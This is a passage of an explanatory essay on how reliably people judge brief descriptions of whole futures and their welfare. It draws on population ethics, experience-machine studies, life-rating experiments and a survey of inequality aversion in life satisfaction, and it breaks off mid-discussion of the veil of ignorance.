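# How reliably people judge summary descriptions of whole futures and the welfare in them

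## What a judge of a whole future is asked to do

A summary description states a few features of a life, a population or a future in a sentence or a paragraph and leaves the rest open. For example, "No one suffers and people are generally satisfied with their lives" describes a whole future. Philosophers, psychologists and people who plan for the very long run ask others, or themselves, to judge from such descriptions whether a future is good, whether it is better than some alternative, or whether it is worth a risk to reach. How far to trust these judgments is partly a question for psychology, because people misread descriptions and change their answers. It is also a question for moral philosophy, because nobody can rate the welfare of an entire population without taking a position, knowingly or not, on several disputed points.

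The sentence leaves much for the judge to fill in. "No one" may cover only human beings, or every animal that can feel, or artificial minds too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, the most common view is that a single account of welfare holds for every individual whose life can go well or badly, including non-human animals and perhaps AI systems. A future of contented people who keep ten billion miserable hens in cages therefore fits the sentence only if hens do not count. "Suffers" needs a threshold, because counting a bad toothache would rule out every future with ordinary human bodies in it, while counting only lifelong agony would let through a lot of misery. "Generally" could mean 95 people in 100 or 51, or it could mean that each person is satisfied on most days. The sentence also leaves out what the satisfaction is based on. It doesn't specify how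 many people there are or how long they last, so a village of 300 that dies out after one generation fits it as well as a civilisation of trillions that lasts a million years.

### What the satisfaction rests on

Welfare, or well-being, is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. One measure of it is life satisfaction, a person's overall rating of their life, usually from 0 to 10. Whether this is a good measure depends on what welfare consists of, and philosophers usually sort theories of welfare into three families.

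Hedonists hold that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, a device that would give people whatever experiences they most value, such as writing a great novel, without their knowing that none of it is real. Nozick thought plugging in would be a big mistake. If the whole population of the future plugged in, no one would suffer, everyone would be satisfied, and a consistent hedonist would have no objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry warns against treating the experience machine as a quick refutation of hedonism. Hedonists can reply that people's aversion to the machine comes from common-sense beliefs that are useful for getting pleasure, since people who pursue pleasure directly tend to find less of it.

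Desire theorists hold that welfare is the fulfilment of a person's desires. The novelist in the machine wanted to write a novel and has not written one, so that desire is unfulfilled. Derek Parfit's example of a free and plentiful drug raises a problem for theories that simply add up fulfilled desires. The drug gives no pleasure, but users crave it every morning and suffer badly without it. Addicts with a secure supply would each have a strong desire fulfilled every day. A theory can avoid counting this as high welfare by giving priority to desires about the shape of one's whole life, since the addicts would rather not have become addicted. But that theory still has trouble with a young monk who has lived in a monastery since childhood and chooses to stay because he has no conception of life outside. A future full of such people could produce very high satisfaction scores. Some theorists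 therefore ask what a person would want if fully informed. People disagree about whether this gives the right answer in John Rawls's example of a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count blades of grass.

Objective-list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people independently of pleasure or desire. Critics call this view elitist, and some list theorists respond with a hybrid theory, in which a listed item benefits a person only if it also brings pleasure or fulfils a desire. On either view, the sentence about satisfied people is seriously incomplete, because a judge cannot tell from it whether those people know anything or have any friends.

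Whichever theory is right, most ways of adding up the welfare of different lives also need a neutral level, set at zero, where a life is neither good nor bad for the person living it. A person in terrible and permanent agony is below it. Satisfaction scores don't show where this level is, because someone who rates their life at 3 out of 10 might be well above it or well below it.

### Two worlds that fit the same sentence

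A judge who has settled who counts and what welfare is must still combine many lives into one verdict. Hilary Greaves's *Population axiology* surveys rival rules for doing this. Suppose a population has *n* people with average welfare *w*. On the total view, its value is its summed welfare, *n* × *w*. On the average view, its value is its welfare per person, *w*. On the critical-level view, a life adds value to the extent that its welfare is above a set positive level, *c*, and subtracts value to the extent that it is below, so the population's value is *n* × (*w* − *c*).

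Suppose that "satisfied" means a welfare of at least +20, "generally" means 80% of people, and nobody suffers in either of two worlds. World P has 1 billion people, 80% of them at +60 and 20% at +1. World Q has 100 billion people, 80% at +20 and 20% at +1. Everyone in both worlds is above the neutral level, so both worlds fit the sentence. Average welfare is 48.2 in P and 16.2 in Q.

| View | World P | World Q | Better world |
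|---|---|---|---|
| Average | +48.2 | +16.2 | P |
| Total | +48.2 billion | +1,620 billion | Q |
| Critical level at +15 | +33.2 billion | +120 billion | Q |
| Critical level at +18 | +30.2 billion | −180 billion | P |

Two people can read the same sentence, picture exactly the same two worlds, and rank them in opposite orders because they hold different critical levels. With a critical level of +18, Q is even worse than a world with nobody in it. The ranking of P and Q flips at a critical level of about 15.9, and few people could say whether theirs is above or below that. Some theorists replace the single level with a range. On these critical-range views, as *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology* defines them, adding a life with welfare inside the range makes the new population incommensurable with the old one. If the range runs from 15 to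 18, and a world counts as better only when it is better at every level in the range, neither P nor Q is better.

The position of zero matters just as much. Someone who thinks that lives at +18 on this scale are only just worth living will subtract 18 from every figure, and the total view then gives exactly the bottom row of the table. A mistake about the neutral level can therefore cause as large an error as a mistaken moral theory. Such a shift never changes how the average view ranks P and Q, but counting other beings can. Greaves compares populations that include everyone who ever lives. Suppose that 10,000 billion other beings, most of them animals long dead, have an average welfare of +5. Adding P to them raises the overall average by about 0.004 and adding Q raises it by about 0.11, so on the average view Q is now the better addition. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney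 and Thomas, 2020) shows more generally that, given a large enough background population, many views on which value is not a simple sum converge in their implications with some view on which it is.

The length of a future matters in much the same way as the number of people in it. Greaves and Ord write that, other things being equal, the continuation and expansion of humanity are extremely important on the total view and matters of relative indifference on the average view.

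None of these rules is safe enough to adopt by default. The total view leads to the Repugnant Conclusion, that some vast population of lives barely worth living is better than a large population of excellent lives. The average and critical-level views lead to the Sadistic Conclusion, that adding people with terrible lives can be better than adding people with lives worth living. Suppose we add to P either 1 billion people at +1 or 10 million people at −50. The first addition lowers the average to 24.6 and the second only to 47.2, so the second is better on the average view. It is also better on a critical-level view with the level set at +18, where the first addition loses 17 billion and the second 0.68 billion. Greaves also describes a series of impossibility theorems, which prove that no ranking of populations can meet all the conditions in various very plausible sets. She concludes that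 choosing a view seems to mean choosing "which intuition one is least unwilling to give up".

This arithmetic assumes there are quantities to add. Knutsson (2016) argues that to say whether happiness outweighs suffering across a population, one must be able to measure both on a single ratio scale that applies to everybody. On such a scale, Ann's suffering could be twice the size of the happiness of each of three other people, and the sum would be −2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 1. Most economists reject the idea that happiness and suffering can be measured this way, though philosophers tend to be somewhat more hopeful. Knutsson does not believe such quantities exist, and he suspects that claims about the net balance of a future are partly value judgements. If he is right, the +60 and +20 above are somebody's valuation of those lives, and no measurement could settle a dispute about them.

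### Testing a judgement when no answer key exists

Nobody has a list of futures with their correct values, so we can't check judgments of whole futures the way an engineer can check a thermometer against boiling water. Critics of arguing from imagined cases, including Robert Cummins and Jonathan Weinberg, make a similar point their main objection. They argue that because no one can calibrate philosophical intuitions, no one can rule out that quirks of the human mind deeply distort the theories built on them. Irikefe sets out this argument in *Synthese* in order to resist its sceptical conclusion.

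Researchers can still test reliability indirectly, without knowing the right answer. A reliable judgement stays the same when irrelevant things change, changes when relevant things change, and holds up after the judge has understood the description and reflected on it.

A judge must first understand which futures a description covers. If a judge calls the described future good while picturing one version of it, and is then dismayed to learn that the description also fits another, the verdict was only about the version they pictured. Researchers can detect this by asking people to restate the description or to pick out which of several detailed futures it covers.

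Stability on retest means giving the same answer to the same question some days or weeks later. The evidence from other moral judgements is not encouraging. *How stable are moral judgments* (Imperfect Cognitions, 2022) describes a study in which Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and his colleagues asked people in two separate waves about sacrificial dilemmas, cases in which saving several people requires the death of one. Some participants judged differently in the two waves. The team looked into three explanations and found no support for any. One was that the dilemmas are unusually hard, but retest correlations for other moral questionnaires were no better. Rehren, in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, compared the dilemmas with two standard questionnaires about moral values and found similar stability in all of them. He also found that reasoned changes of mind could not easily explain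 the shifts. This matters because a judge who revises an answer for a good reason has done nothing wrong. None of this research concerned whole futures, so it gives reason to suspect that verdicts on them are unstable too, but it can't be used to estimate how often they would change.

A framing effect occurs when people answer differently because the same facts are worded differently, for example as "80% are satisfied" or "20% are not satisfied". Earlier experiments gave each wording to a different group of people. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that this design alone cannot show how large the effects are. They tested four types of framing effect by giving the same people both wordings, and concluded that the results strengthen the evidence against the reliability of moral judgments.

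Testers do not always agree on what counts as mere wording, though. David Althaus, in *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization*, expects people to answer differently depending on whether a question is about "preserving" a world or "creating" one. That difference is substantive for anyone who shares Jan Narveson's view that morality favours making people happy but is neutral about creating happy people. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a survey of this research, includes the same caution that calling a factor morally irrelevant already assumes part of a moral theory, even if some factors look irrelevant on nearly every theory.

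The same problem affects tests of whether judges respond to relevant facts. If a tester multiplies the population by 100, changes nothing else, and gets the same verdict, then on the total view the judge shows scope insensitivity (judging outcomes of very different size as about equally good), but on the average view the judge is correct. A careful tester will therefore also vary something that matters on all the views above, for example by raising everyone's welfare by 10 points.

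Coherence between answers is easier to check, because it requires no theory of value. If a person rates world P higher than world Q when seeing each alone, but picks Q when seeing them side by side, the two answers are inconsistent whichever world is better. Landy, Lemli and colleagues, in *Moral preference reversals*, found reversals of this kind in six studies of sacrificial dilemmas with 719 participants. Which of two actions participants judged more moral could depend on how they were asked. Even thoughtful people can be incoherent, because the impossibility theorems show that certain compelling conditions can't all be true together. Anyone who finds all of them compelling will have to give up at least one.

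The last requirement is that the verdict survive reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes the standard account of reflection in ethics, John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium. A person starts from considered judgements, made when well informed, calm and with nothing to gain, looks for principles that would explain them, and then revises both in the light of argument until they fit. A judge of the sentence would have to look at P and Q, learn what each view implies, and see whether the first verdict still stands. However, a 2015 study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that professional philosophers were prone to order and framing effects, and that neither reflection nor expertise on the topic reduced them.

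### What a pass would be worth

If someone's judgement of a future passes all these tests, how much that matters depends on what makes a future good.

Moral realists think that whether one world is better than another is a fact independent of anyone's opinion, so for them the tests are mainly a way of catching errors. Incompatible verdicts on the same future cannot both be true, so a judge who gives both has been wrong at least once. Passing is weaker evidence of being right, because a judge can be consistently wrong, like bathroom scales that read two kilos heavy every morning. A bias that evolution or upbringing has given to everybody could survive retesting, rewording and a good deal of reflection. Richard Brandt made a similar objection to reflective equilibrium. He argued that a person's firm belief in something is no reason to think it credible, and that a set of beliefs can be coherent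 and still be fiction. Defenders reply that someone whose views fit with everything else they have considered is at least somewhat better placed than someone who never checked.

Other philosophers think that value depends on people's considered attitudes, so that a good future is roughly one that people would favour after informed reflection. On this view, a judge who passes is much closer to being right, because there is no further fact for a stable, informed and reflective verdict to miss. A judge who fails by answering one way on Monday and another on Friday may have no settled attitude to report. But the attitude that counts is towards the future itself, details included, and people can be wrong about what they would favour if they knew the details. It also matters whose attitudes count. Althaus imagines a hedonist and an AI that wants paperclips and hates spam email. They agree that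 the future will hold a thousand times as much pleasure as suffering and ten times as many spam emails as paperclips. The hedonist is right to be pleased and the AI is right to be appalled, each by its own values.

Agreement proves little on either reading. If nine people in ten call the future in the sentence good, they may be picturing different futures: one P, another Q, another a planet of experience machines. They might disagree after reading a page of detail. If they do picture the same future, they may agree because they share a culture, and a shared bias produces agreement as easily as shared insight does. People who agree in their first reactions may also never agree in their considered attitudes. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, built a model in which every member of a community is guaranteed to reach equilibrium, and found it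 surprisingly hard to get the community to settle on a small number of equilibria. Disagreement among careful judges therefore doesn't prove that any of them was careless. T. M. Scanlon advises people in that position to go back and find where they diverged: in the judgements they started from, in a later revision, or in the principles they thought to consider.

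## Judging one life from a summary

To judge how well a whole population lives, people need some view of how well individual lives go. Psychologists have studied that simpler judgement by describing one life in a few sentences and asking people to rate it.

### Five extra years

*End Effects of Rated Life Quality* (Diener, Wirtz and Oishi, 2001) reports three studies of this kind. LitCharts' study guide to Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* describes one of the stories used. A woman called Jen never marries and has no children. She is extremely happy all her life, until a car crash kills her instantly and painlessly. Some participants read that she died at 30, and others at 60. In another version, she lived five more years that were pleasant but less so than before. The researchers asked how much total happiness Jen had experienced.

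Whether Jen lived to 30 or to 60 made no difference to the answers. But participants rated a wonderful life that ended abruptly as better than the same life with some mildly pleasant years added. The researchers called this the James Dean Effect, after the film star who died young in a car crash. Participants also rated a terrible life as more desirable if it went on for some moderately bad years than if it ended before them. The researchers called this the Alexander Solzhenitsyn Effect, after the Russian writer who survived the Soviet labour camps.

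Suppose, for illustration, that each of Jen's wonderful years is worth +9 and each of her milder years +4. Her total is 270 if she dies at 30, 290 if she dies at 35 and 540 if she dies at 60. Her average per year is 9, 8.3 and 9. The ratings followed the average, although the question was about the total. If we reverse the signs for the terrible life, adding five moderately bad years lowers the total from −270 to −290 but raises the average from −9 to −8.3. Both results are what we would expect if people judged how good a typical year was and ignored the number of years, which psychologists call duration neglect. Averaging can't be the whole explanation, because the milder years changed the ratings less when the researchers put them in the middle of the life than at the end, and their position doesn't affect the average.

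Some philosophers would defend part of this. They think a life is more than the sum of its moments, and that a life which improves is better than one which declines, even if both contain the same amount of happiness. On this view, Jen's last years spoil the shape of her life, and a terrible life is a little better if it eases towards the end. That could justify giving extra weight to endings. It doesn't justify the answers about total happiness, because the shape of a life doesn't affect how much happiness it contains. It also doesn't explain why lives of 30 and 60 years were rated the same. Both lives have the same shape, since they stay very happy and then end suddenly, but few people would agree that another thirty wonderful years of their own would be worth nothing.

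Events after a person's death can change how people rate that person's life. In *Posthumous events affect rated quality and happiness of lives* (Rozin and Stellar, 2009), 68 students rated eighteen short life stories on scales from 0 to 100. In one, Alex discovers a drug that cures a painful disease and enjoys the world's praise until he dies at 75. A longer version adds that after his death the drug turns out to cause serious birth defects. The average rating for how good his life was fell from 86.0 to 57.9. A desire theorist could accept that, since Alex wanted to help people and ended up harming them. But the rating for how much happiness his life contained also fell, from 84.8 to 71.7, although Alex never learned of the harm. Ratings rose for a political activist who dies in prison and later becomes a national hero, by 21.5 points for goodness and 8.8 for happiness.

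Rozin and Stellar suggest that participants may have let their general impression of a story affect every rating, or may have failed to set aside knowledge that Alex lacked. They also checked whether people were rating how good a story each life made. A separate group of 38 students rated how engaging the stories were, and across seventeen stories those ratings had almost no correlation (0.06) with the ratings of the lives. The activist's vindication was rated the most engaging story and nearly the worst life. This counts against the idea that people reward an exciting plot, but not against the view that the order of events matters to welfare, because a life can improve steadily without making an engaging story.

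The same experiment included a small retest. The first and last stories both described an ordinary man who works hard, raises two children and goes fly-fishing, and only his name differed. The average goodness rating changed by only 2.9 points between the two, but individual students' ratings were less stable. Their first and second ratings correlated at 0.70 for goodness, 0.59 for happiness and 0.44 for unhappiness, even though students gave both ratings in one sitting.

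### Whether feeling satisfied is enough

Jen's story assumes that happiness is what should be added up. Nozick's experience machine tests that assumption. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reproduces his 1989 version, which tries to rule out irrelevant reasons for refusing to connect. Friendly, trustworthy aliens provide the machines, and users connect for life. Everyone else has the same offer, so nobody needs to stay behind to help others. A hedonist with an ordinary life should accept.

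Most people say they would refuse to plug into Nozick's experience machine. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013), 66 of 79 students (84%) chose reality when given Nozick's original 1974 scenario. In *Nozick's experience machine* (Hindriks and Douven, 2018), which used a shorter version, 71% did. Philosophers usually infer that people care about reality for its own sake, and that the best explanation of this is that contact with reality is good in itself. This inference is weaker if other explanations of the refusals are plausible, and one possibility is that people don't accept the terms of the story. About a third of those who refused in the Weijers study gave reasons that broke the scenario's rules, such as a worry that the machine might malfunction. Training in philosophy doesn't seem to prevent this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy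 reports a 2018 study by Löhr in which 46% of the philosophers who chose reality, and 39% of the laypeople, showed similar failures of imagination.

Another rival explanation is status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. The bias is common outside philosophy. In *Revisiting status quo bias*, Xiao, Lam and colleagues reran four decision problems from a classic 1988 study and found it again in three. Readers of Nozick's story believe they already live in reality, so choosing reality also means choosing no change. Felipe De Brigard separated the two in a 2010 experiment by reversing the story. In The Chronicle of Higher Education's retelling, a man tells you that your entire life has been a computer program and asks whether you would like to be unplugged. Some students were told that their real life was in a maximum-security prison, others that they were really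 a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, and others only that life outside was nothing like the one they knew.

Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, points out that this reversal only shifts the bias in favour of the machine, since the machine is now the status quo. Weijers tried to remove the bias by having his students advise a stranger called Boris, who had unknowingly spent half his life in reality and half in a machine, and had enjoyed the machine far more. Rowland gave 81 people online the same story, altered so that Boris would be equally happy either way. *Experience Machine Experiments*, the slides of a conference talk by Weijers (2018), describes two more tests. One was an updated version of Nozick's offer, and the other added that the participant's family and friends had all moved into machines of their own.

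| Choice | Tested by | Machine | Reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug in (Nozick's 1974 story) | Weijers | 16% | 84% |
| Plug in (short version) | Hindriks and Douven | 29% | 71% |
| Unplug, to a prison | De Brigard | 87% | 13% |
| Unplug, to riches in Monaco | De Brigard | 50% | 50% |
| Unplug, to an unfamiliar life | De Brigard | 59% | 41% |
| Boris, happier in the machine | Weijers | 55% | 45% |
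| Boris, equally happy in both | Rowland | 10% | 90% |
| Plug in (updated version) | Weijers | 42% | 58% |
| Plug in, family already in machines | Weijers | 68% | 32% |

The fall to 13%, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites as a sign of status quo bias, comes from the version in which reality is a prison, and a student could refuse prison without being attached to the status quo. The Monaco version is better evidence of this bias, because half the students turned down reality even though it offered both the truth and great wealth. But De Brigard had only 24 students in each group, so one student changes a result by about four percentage points, and he never gave the same groups Nozick's own story for comparison.

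Weijers's tests allow a rough estimate of how much status quo bias matters. The share of participants choosing reality fell by about 40 points, from 84% in Nozick's story to 45% in the story of Boris. Weijers traces 16 of those points to removing distractions, such as the fear of a faulty machine. Another 12 came from deciding for a stranger instead of oneself, and another 12 from splitting the stranger's past evenly between machine and reality. Only the last change is purely about the status quo, but people are presumably less attached to a stranger's life than to their own, so some of the effect of deciding for a stranger may also be status quo bias. The bias would then account for between 12 and 24 of the original 84 points. That is a large effect, but 45% of participants still chose reality for Boris when it was the much less enjoyable option.

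Some of this attachment may not be a bias. Basil Smith, another critic of De Brigard's experiments, argued that leaving the machine means losing everyone you know, and that refusing to give up your family for an unknown life isn't irrational. The 2018 results support him. Acceptance rose from 42% to 68% when participants learned that their family and friends had already left for machines of their own, although both groups were told to ignore any effect on others. Reluctance to take risks is another possible explanation, which De Brigard (2025) now mentions alongside status quo bias in *Reality Doesn't Matter*.

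Rowland's result is by far the most lopsided of those favoring reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy dismisses it because participants couldn't answer that the two lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist would say. Rowland has a fair reply, which is that he asked people to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 who picked reality said it made no difference. A more serious problem is that Boris gave up no pleasure by choosing reality, so anyone with the slightest doubt that pleasure is all that matters should choose it too. The result therefore shows that people give reality some weight, but not how much. Rowland suggests that many people value both things and value pleasure more, which would explain why the answer changed so sharply when the machine offered Boris a far happier life. Artificial happiness doesn't seem to be the main objection, since 53% of participants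 in Hindriks and Douven's study accepted an experience pill, which improves how life feels but leaves people in the real world.

A summary that says only that everyone is satisfied leaves out something most respondents care about, though they might still accept some satisfied lives without it.

### Happiness against health and money

In *Would You Choose to be Happy?*, Adler, Dolan and Kavetsos (2015) asked 6,437 people in the UK and 6,555 in the US to choose between ordinary lives, most of them described in two sentences. One choice was between being satisfied with life but short of the money to get by, and having enough money but being dissatisfied. The researchers set each of three kinds of subjective welfare (satisfaction, day-to-day happiness and a sense that life is worthwhile) against income, physical health, family, career success and education.

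Averaged over all the pairs, roughly three-fifths of people in both countries preferred the life with more subjective welfare. The figure was about the same whether they were asked "Which life would you choose?" or "Which life is better?". The preference was stronger for happiness than for satisfaction or a sense of worth. Summary descriptions tend to use the word "satisfied", so they describe a kind of welfare that people were more willing to give up than happiness. Where the researchers found a clear effect of people's own circumstances, happier people were more likely to choose the happy life, and people who already had more of the competing good were more likely to choose that.

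In earlier work, Benjamin and colleagues found that people chose the option they expected to make them happier 83% of the time, which suggested that people care about little except happiness. Adler and colleagues think this figure overstates how much people prioritize happiness, because someone might take a well-paid job for the money and also expect the money to make them happy. In their own survey, they avoid this problem by stating the level of happiness outright.

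The big exception was health, for which people were far more willing to give up happiness. In one of the survey's longer descriptions, Michael is fit, grumpy and often anxious and rates his happiness at 4 out of 10, while Justin has a chronic disease and moderate pain several times a day but is cheerful and rates his at 8. Someone who would rather be Michael may value health for its own sake. They may also not believe that a man in Justin's condition could be an 8, in which case they have judged a different life from the one described.

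### Two ways to misread an unfamiliar life

There is good reason to suspect disbelief of this kind, because healthy people badly overestimate how much illness lowers satisfaction. Walasek, Brown and Ovens (2019), in *Subjective well-being and valuation of future health states*, asked people online how various health problems would change their life satisfaction, and analysed 447 sets of answers. They compared these forecasts with figures that other researchers had derived from a British household survey, in which people reported both their health and their satisfaction. For the worst level of mental health, the forecasts implied a drop in life satisfaction of about 71%, compared with 14.5% from the household survey. Participants overestimated the drop for every kind of health problem, usually several times over, though they correctly predicted that severe mental illness does more damage than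 severe pain or physical limitation.

The usual explanations are that people concentrate on the illness and forget the rest of life, that they don't foresee how they would adapt, and that they project their present feelings onto the future. Walasek and colleagues hoped that some distance would help, so they asked some participants about an average person and others about themselves in their late sixties. Neither change made much difference. That is discouraging for people who judge whole futures, because they are always thinking about distant strangers. The forecasters and the people in the household survey were different groups, so the exact size of the error is uncertain, but that difference alone is unlikely to explain a fivefold gap. A judge who reads that a future contains a lot of chronic illness will probably think worse of it than its inhabitants would.

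The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum warn of an error in the other direction. People who have been poor or powerless for a long time may learn to want only what they can expect to get, and be content when they get it. A woman whose family kept her out of school and who needs her husband's permission to leave the house might rate her life at 8 if she has never pictured any other. Sen and Nussbaum would say that her score is a poor guide to how well she lives, and that we should also look at what she is able to do and be.

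She and Justin both rate their lives an 8. An outsider who discounts both scores will repeat the mistake healthy people make about illness, but accepting both would mean overlooking her confinement. More information could help to distinguish the two cases. If Justin was healthy until he was 40, he can compare life with and without his illness, whereas she has no such comparison to make. It would also help to know whether she still rated her life an 8 after a few months of going to school and going out as she pleased. If she is cheerful all day and would stay cheerful whatever she learned, the remaining disagreement is about what welfare is rather than about the facts.

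### Misjudging one's own life

Marsh (2014), in *Quality of Life Assessments, Cognitive Reliability, and Procreative Responsibility*, extends the worry to almost everyone. He argues that many people may be in no position to assess their own lives, let alone the lives of future people. If they are in such a position, then many lives, perhaps most, are neither good nor bad but extremely mixed, much more so than people tend to notice. Either way, he thinks, people should be less confident that the children they have will live well. He presents this as a serious possibility rather than a proven conclusion, and distinguishes it from David Benatar's much stronger claim that all human lives are bad.

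Marsh draws his evidence from the psychology of optimism. Most bad events stop affecting people's feelings after about three months, even when the loss is permanent. People recall good events more often than bad ones, and they tend to see misfortunes as having been for the best. The Beatles' original drummer, for example, is apparently glad the band dropped him before it became famous. People also measure themselves against their neighbours, so a hundred years seems like a long life only because few people reach that age. They tend to believe they are happier than most others, which can't be true of most people. Marsh compares these tendencies to the experience machine, since our own minds may also hide the worst of our situation from us.

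He admits that the biases alone don't show that lives are worse than people think, because a biased optimist might happen to live in wonderful circumstances. So he adds that people get ill, age, fail to get much of what they want, and lose their parents. He finds it hard to see how people could still rate their lives so highly unless they failed to appreciate how bad these things are.

The best reply starts from the philosopher David Velleman's view, quoted by Marsh, that the person living a life is usually the most reliable judge of it, though not an infallible one. Velleman adds that the judgement is partly self-fulfilling, because liking something in your life can make it better for you. If a man loses his job and feels fine again by the spring, his quick recovery has spared him years of misery. It is part of how well his life went, not a bias in how he judges it. Most people do overrate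 their position relative to others, but this doesn't show that they overrate their lives, since someone who wrongly thinks they are happier than their neighbours may still be happy. Anyone who wants to overrule people's ratings of their own lives also has to say whose judgement should replace them, and the research on illness suggests that outsiders would often do worse.

Marsh answers that people can judge their own lives better than outsiders do and still be unreliable. He also assumes that welfare has an objective side, in which case believing that one's life goes well isn't enough to make it go well. The strength of the reply he is answering therefore depends on the theory of welfare. It is strong if welfare consists in experience, although a hedonist still has to worry that people remember their pleasures better than their pains when they sum up their lives. If welfare also requires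 things such as knowledge or health, a person can feel fully recovered from a loss that still makes their life worse.

Optimism about one's own life matters more when judging populations than when judging individuals. Marsh notes that some errors may cancel out in a large sample, as when one person rates their whole life too low on a rainy day and another rates theirs too high on a sunny one. But optimism that nearly everyone shares does not cancel out. If each of a billion people overrates their life by one point, the average is one point too high and the total is a billion points too high. Some of the lives that a judge counts as worth living may also be below the neutral level.

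## Choosing between distributions of life satisfaction

The phrase "generally satisfied" leaves open how satisfaction is spread among people. Suppose everyone in one society rates their life 6 out of 10, while in another of the same size, half the people rate theirs 9 and half rate theirs 4. The second society has the higher average, 6.5, but a judge has to decide whether half the people being three points better off than anyone in the first society makes up for the other half being two points worse off.

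Economists answer such questions by using a utility function to convert each level of satisfaction into a value, then adding up the values. If the function is concave, each further point of satisfaction adds less value than the one before. With the natural logarithm, a life at 9 has a value of 2.197 and a life at 4 has a value of 1.386. The average is 1.792, which is exactly the value of a life at 6, because 9 × 4 = 6 × 6. Someone who uses this function is therefore indifferent between the two societies.

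The logarithm belongs to a family of functions in which an extra point for someone at level *u* is worth *u* to the power −α, where α measures aversion to inequality. When α is 0, every point counts equally, and as α rises, points for the worst off count for relatively more.

| Aversion to inequality (α) | Equal level as good as half at 9, half at 4 | Better society |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain average) | 6.5 | Half at 9, half at 4 |
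| 0.5 (square root) | 6.25 | Half at 9, half at 4 |
| 1 (logarithm) | 6 | Neither |
| 2 | 5.5 | Everyone at 6 |
| Unlimited (only the worst off count) | 4 | Everyone at 6 |

Any function in the family that is more curved than the logarithm favours equality. Researchers have recently tried to find out how curved people's own functions are.

### Gambling with satisfaction

For *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025), Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues surveyed 300 people in the UK through the online platform Prolific, with quotas for age, sex and party. They called the sample nationally representative, but in the 2026 journal version they call it only "quasi-representative".

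Participants read about five imaginary people. The luckiest has a job they love, a close family and sport almost every day. The unluckiest is physically unable to work or visit anyone, is always lonely and often struggles to pay the bills. Participants guessed how satisfied each person was, and the median guesses were 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2.

They then faced two kinds of gamble. In the personal kind, a doctor offers you two treatments for a lifelong condition. For example, one will certainly leave you at 6, while the other will raise you to 8 if it works and drop you to 4 if it fails. In the social kind, you are a policymaker choosing between a policy that puts everyone at 6 and one that puts some people at 8 and the rest at 4. The policy applies to you too, but you don't know which group you will be in. This is a version of John Rawls's veil of ignorance, the idea that a just society is one that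 people would choose without knowing their own place in it.

The survey first set the chance of the worse outcome at 1 in 2. Each time a participant refused the gamble, the survey lowered the chance, to 1 in 5, then 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and so on down to 1 in a million. Someone who is indifferent when the chance is *p* gives the two-point loss (1 − *p*)/*p* times as much weight as the two-point gain. The researchers call this ratio λ. A person who refuses at 1 in 2 and accepts at 1 in 5 has a λ between 1 and 4, which the researchers record as 2.2. Someone who refuses at 1 in 5 and accepts at 1 in 10 has a λ between 4 and 9, recorded as 6.1.

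Most participants seem to have understood the task. About 95% rated the imaginary people in a logical order, and participants failed an average of 0.07 attention checks. Of the 297 whose data survived a server problem, 83% settled every gamble, and 90% settled all those without a risk of death. Some of the others said they lacked context or disliked deciding for other people. Twenty people who took a supervised pilot version on video calls showed similar tolerance of risk. Whether participants rated the imaginary people before or after the gambles made no difference.

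The evidence that individual answers are consistent is weaker. The researchers fitted a curve to each participant's eight personal gambles, and only 53% of the curves met the usual standard for a good fit. Each participant answered just four social gambles, the minimum needed to fit a curve, so no answers were left to test it against. Everyone took the survey on a single day, so nobody was retested on a later day.

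### Caution for oneself and for others

In the gambles without death, 79% of participants were averse to personal risk and 87% to social inequality. The median λ was 2.2 for every personal gamble and 6.1 for every social one. In the example above, the median participant preferred a society with everyone at 6 to one with 80% of people at 8 and 20% at 4, which averages 7.2. They accepted the unequal society only when the share at 4 fell to 10%, which raised the average to 7.6.

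Someone who gave the median answer to every social gamble would clearly prefer everyone at 6 to half at 9 and half at 4. For that person, the drop from 6 to 4 matters at least four times as much as the rise from 6 to 8, and the rise from 8 to 10 matters at most a quarter as much as the rise from 6 to 8. They would accept the unequal society only if the share of people at 4 fell from a half to somewhere between a tenth and a quarter.

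The median personal answers are too coarse to show which society people would choose in the example. People with a square-root function and people with a logarithmic one would both refuse all of these gambles at 1 in 2 and accept them all at 1 in 5, so the survey would record a λ of 2.2 for both. Yet the square-root group would prefer the unequal society, while the logarithmic group would be indifferent. A λ of 2.2 therefore shows only that people are somewhat cautious.

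Participants also differed a great deal. In the social gamble with everyone at 6, the middle half ranged from accepting a 1 in 5 share of losers to accepting no more than 1 in 100. Aversion to inequality was almost uncorrelated with position on a left-right political scale (−0.05).

Cooper and colleagues then applied the curves to the whole UK population, whose average life satisfaction was 7.45. By the median social curve, the actual distribution is as good as one in which everyone is at 5.69. That implies accepting a loss of almost 1.8 points of average satisfaction for complete equality. Nobody in the survey considered that trade directly. The figure is inferred from a few answers about simple two-group societies, and the researchers warn that such figures are sensitive to small changes in the distribution. Averaging the participants' curves instead of taking the median cuts the loss to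 0.9 points. Correcting for people's tendency to treat tiny chances as larger than they are lowers all the estimates to between 0.3 and 0.74 points, but the correction extrapolates from experiments with much larger probabilities.

### What the veil measures

A critic could say that these answers aren't moral judgements. Behind a veil of ignorance, a society with half its people at 9 and half at 4 gives me an even chance of either level. I may then choose equality to protect myself from ending up at 4, just as I might buy insurance.

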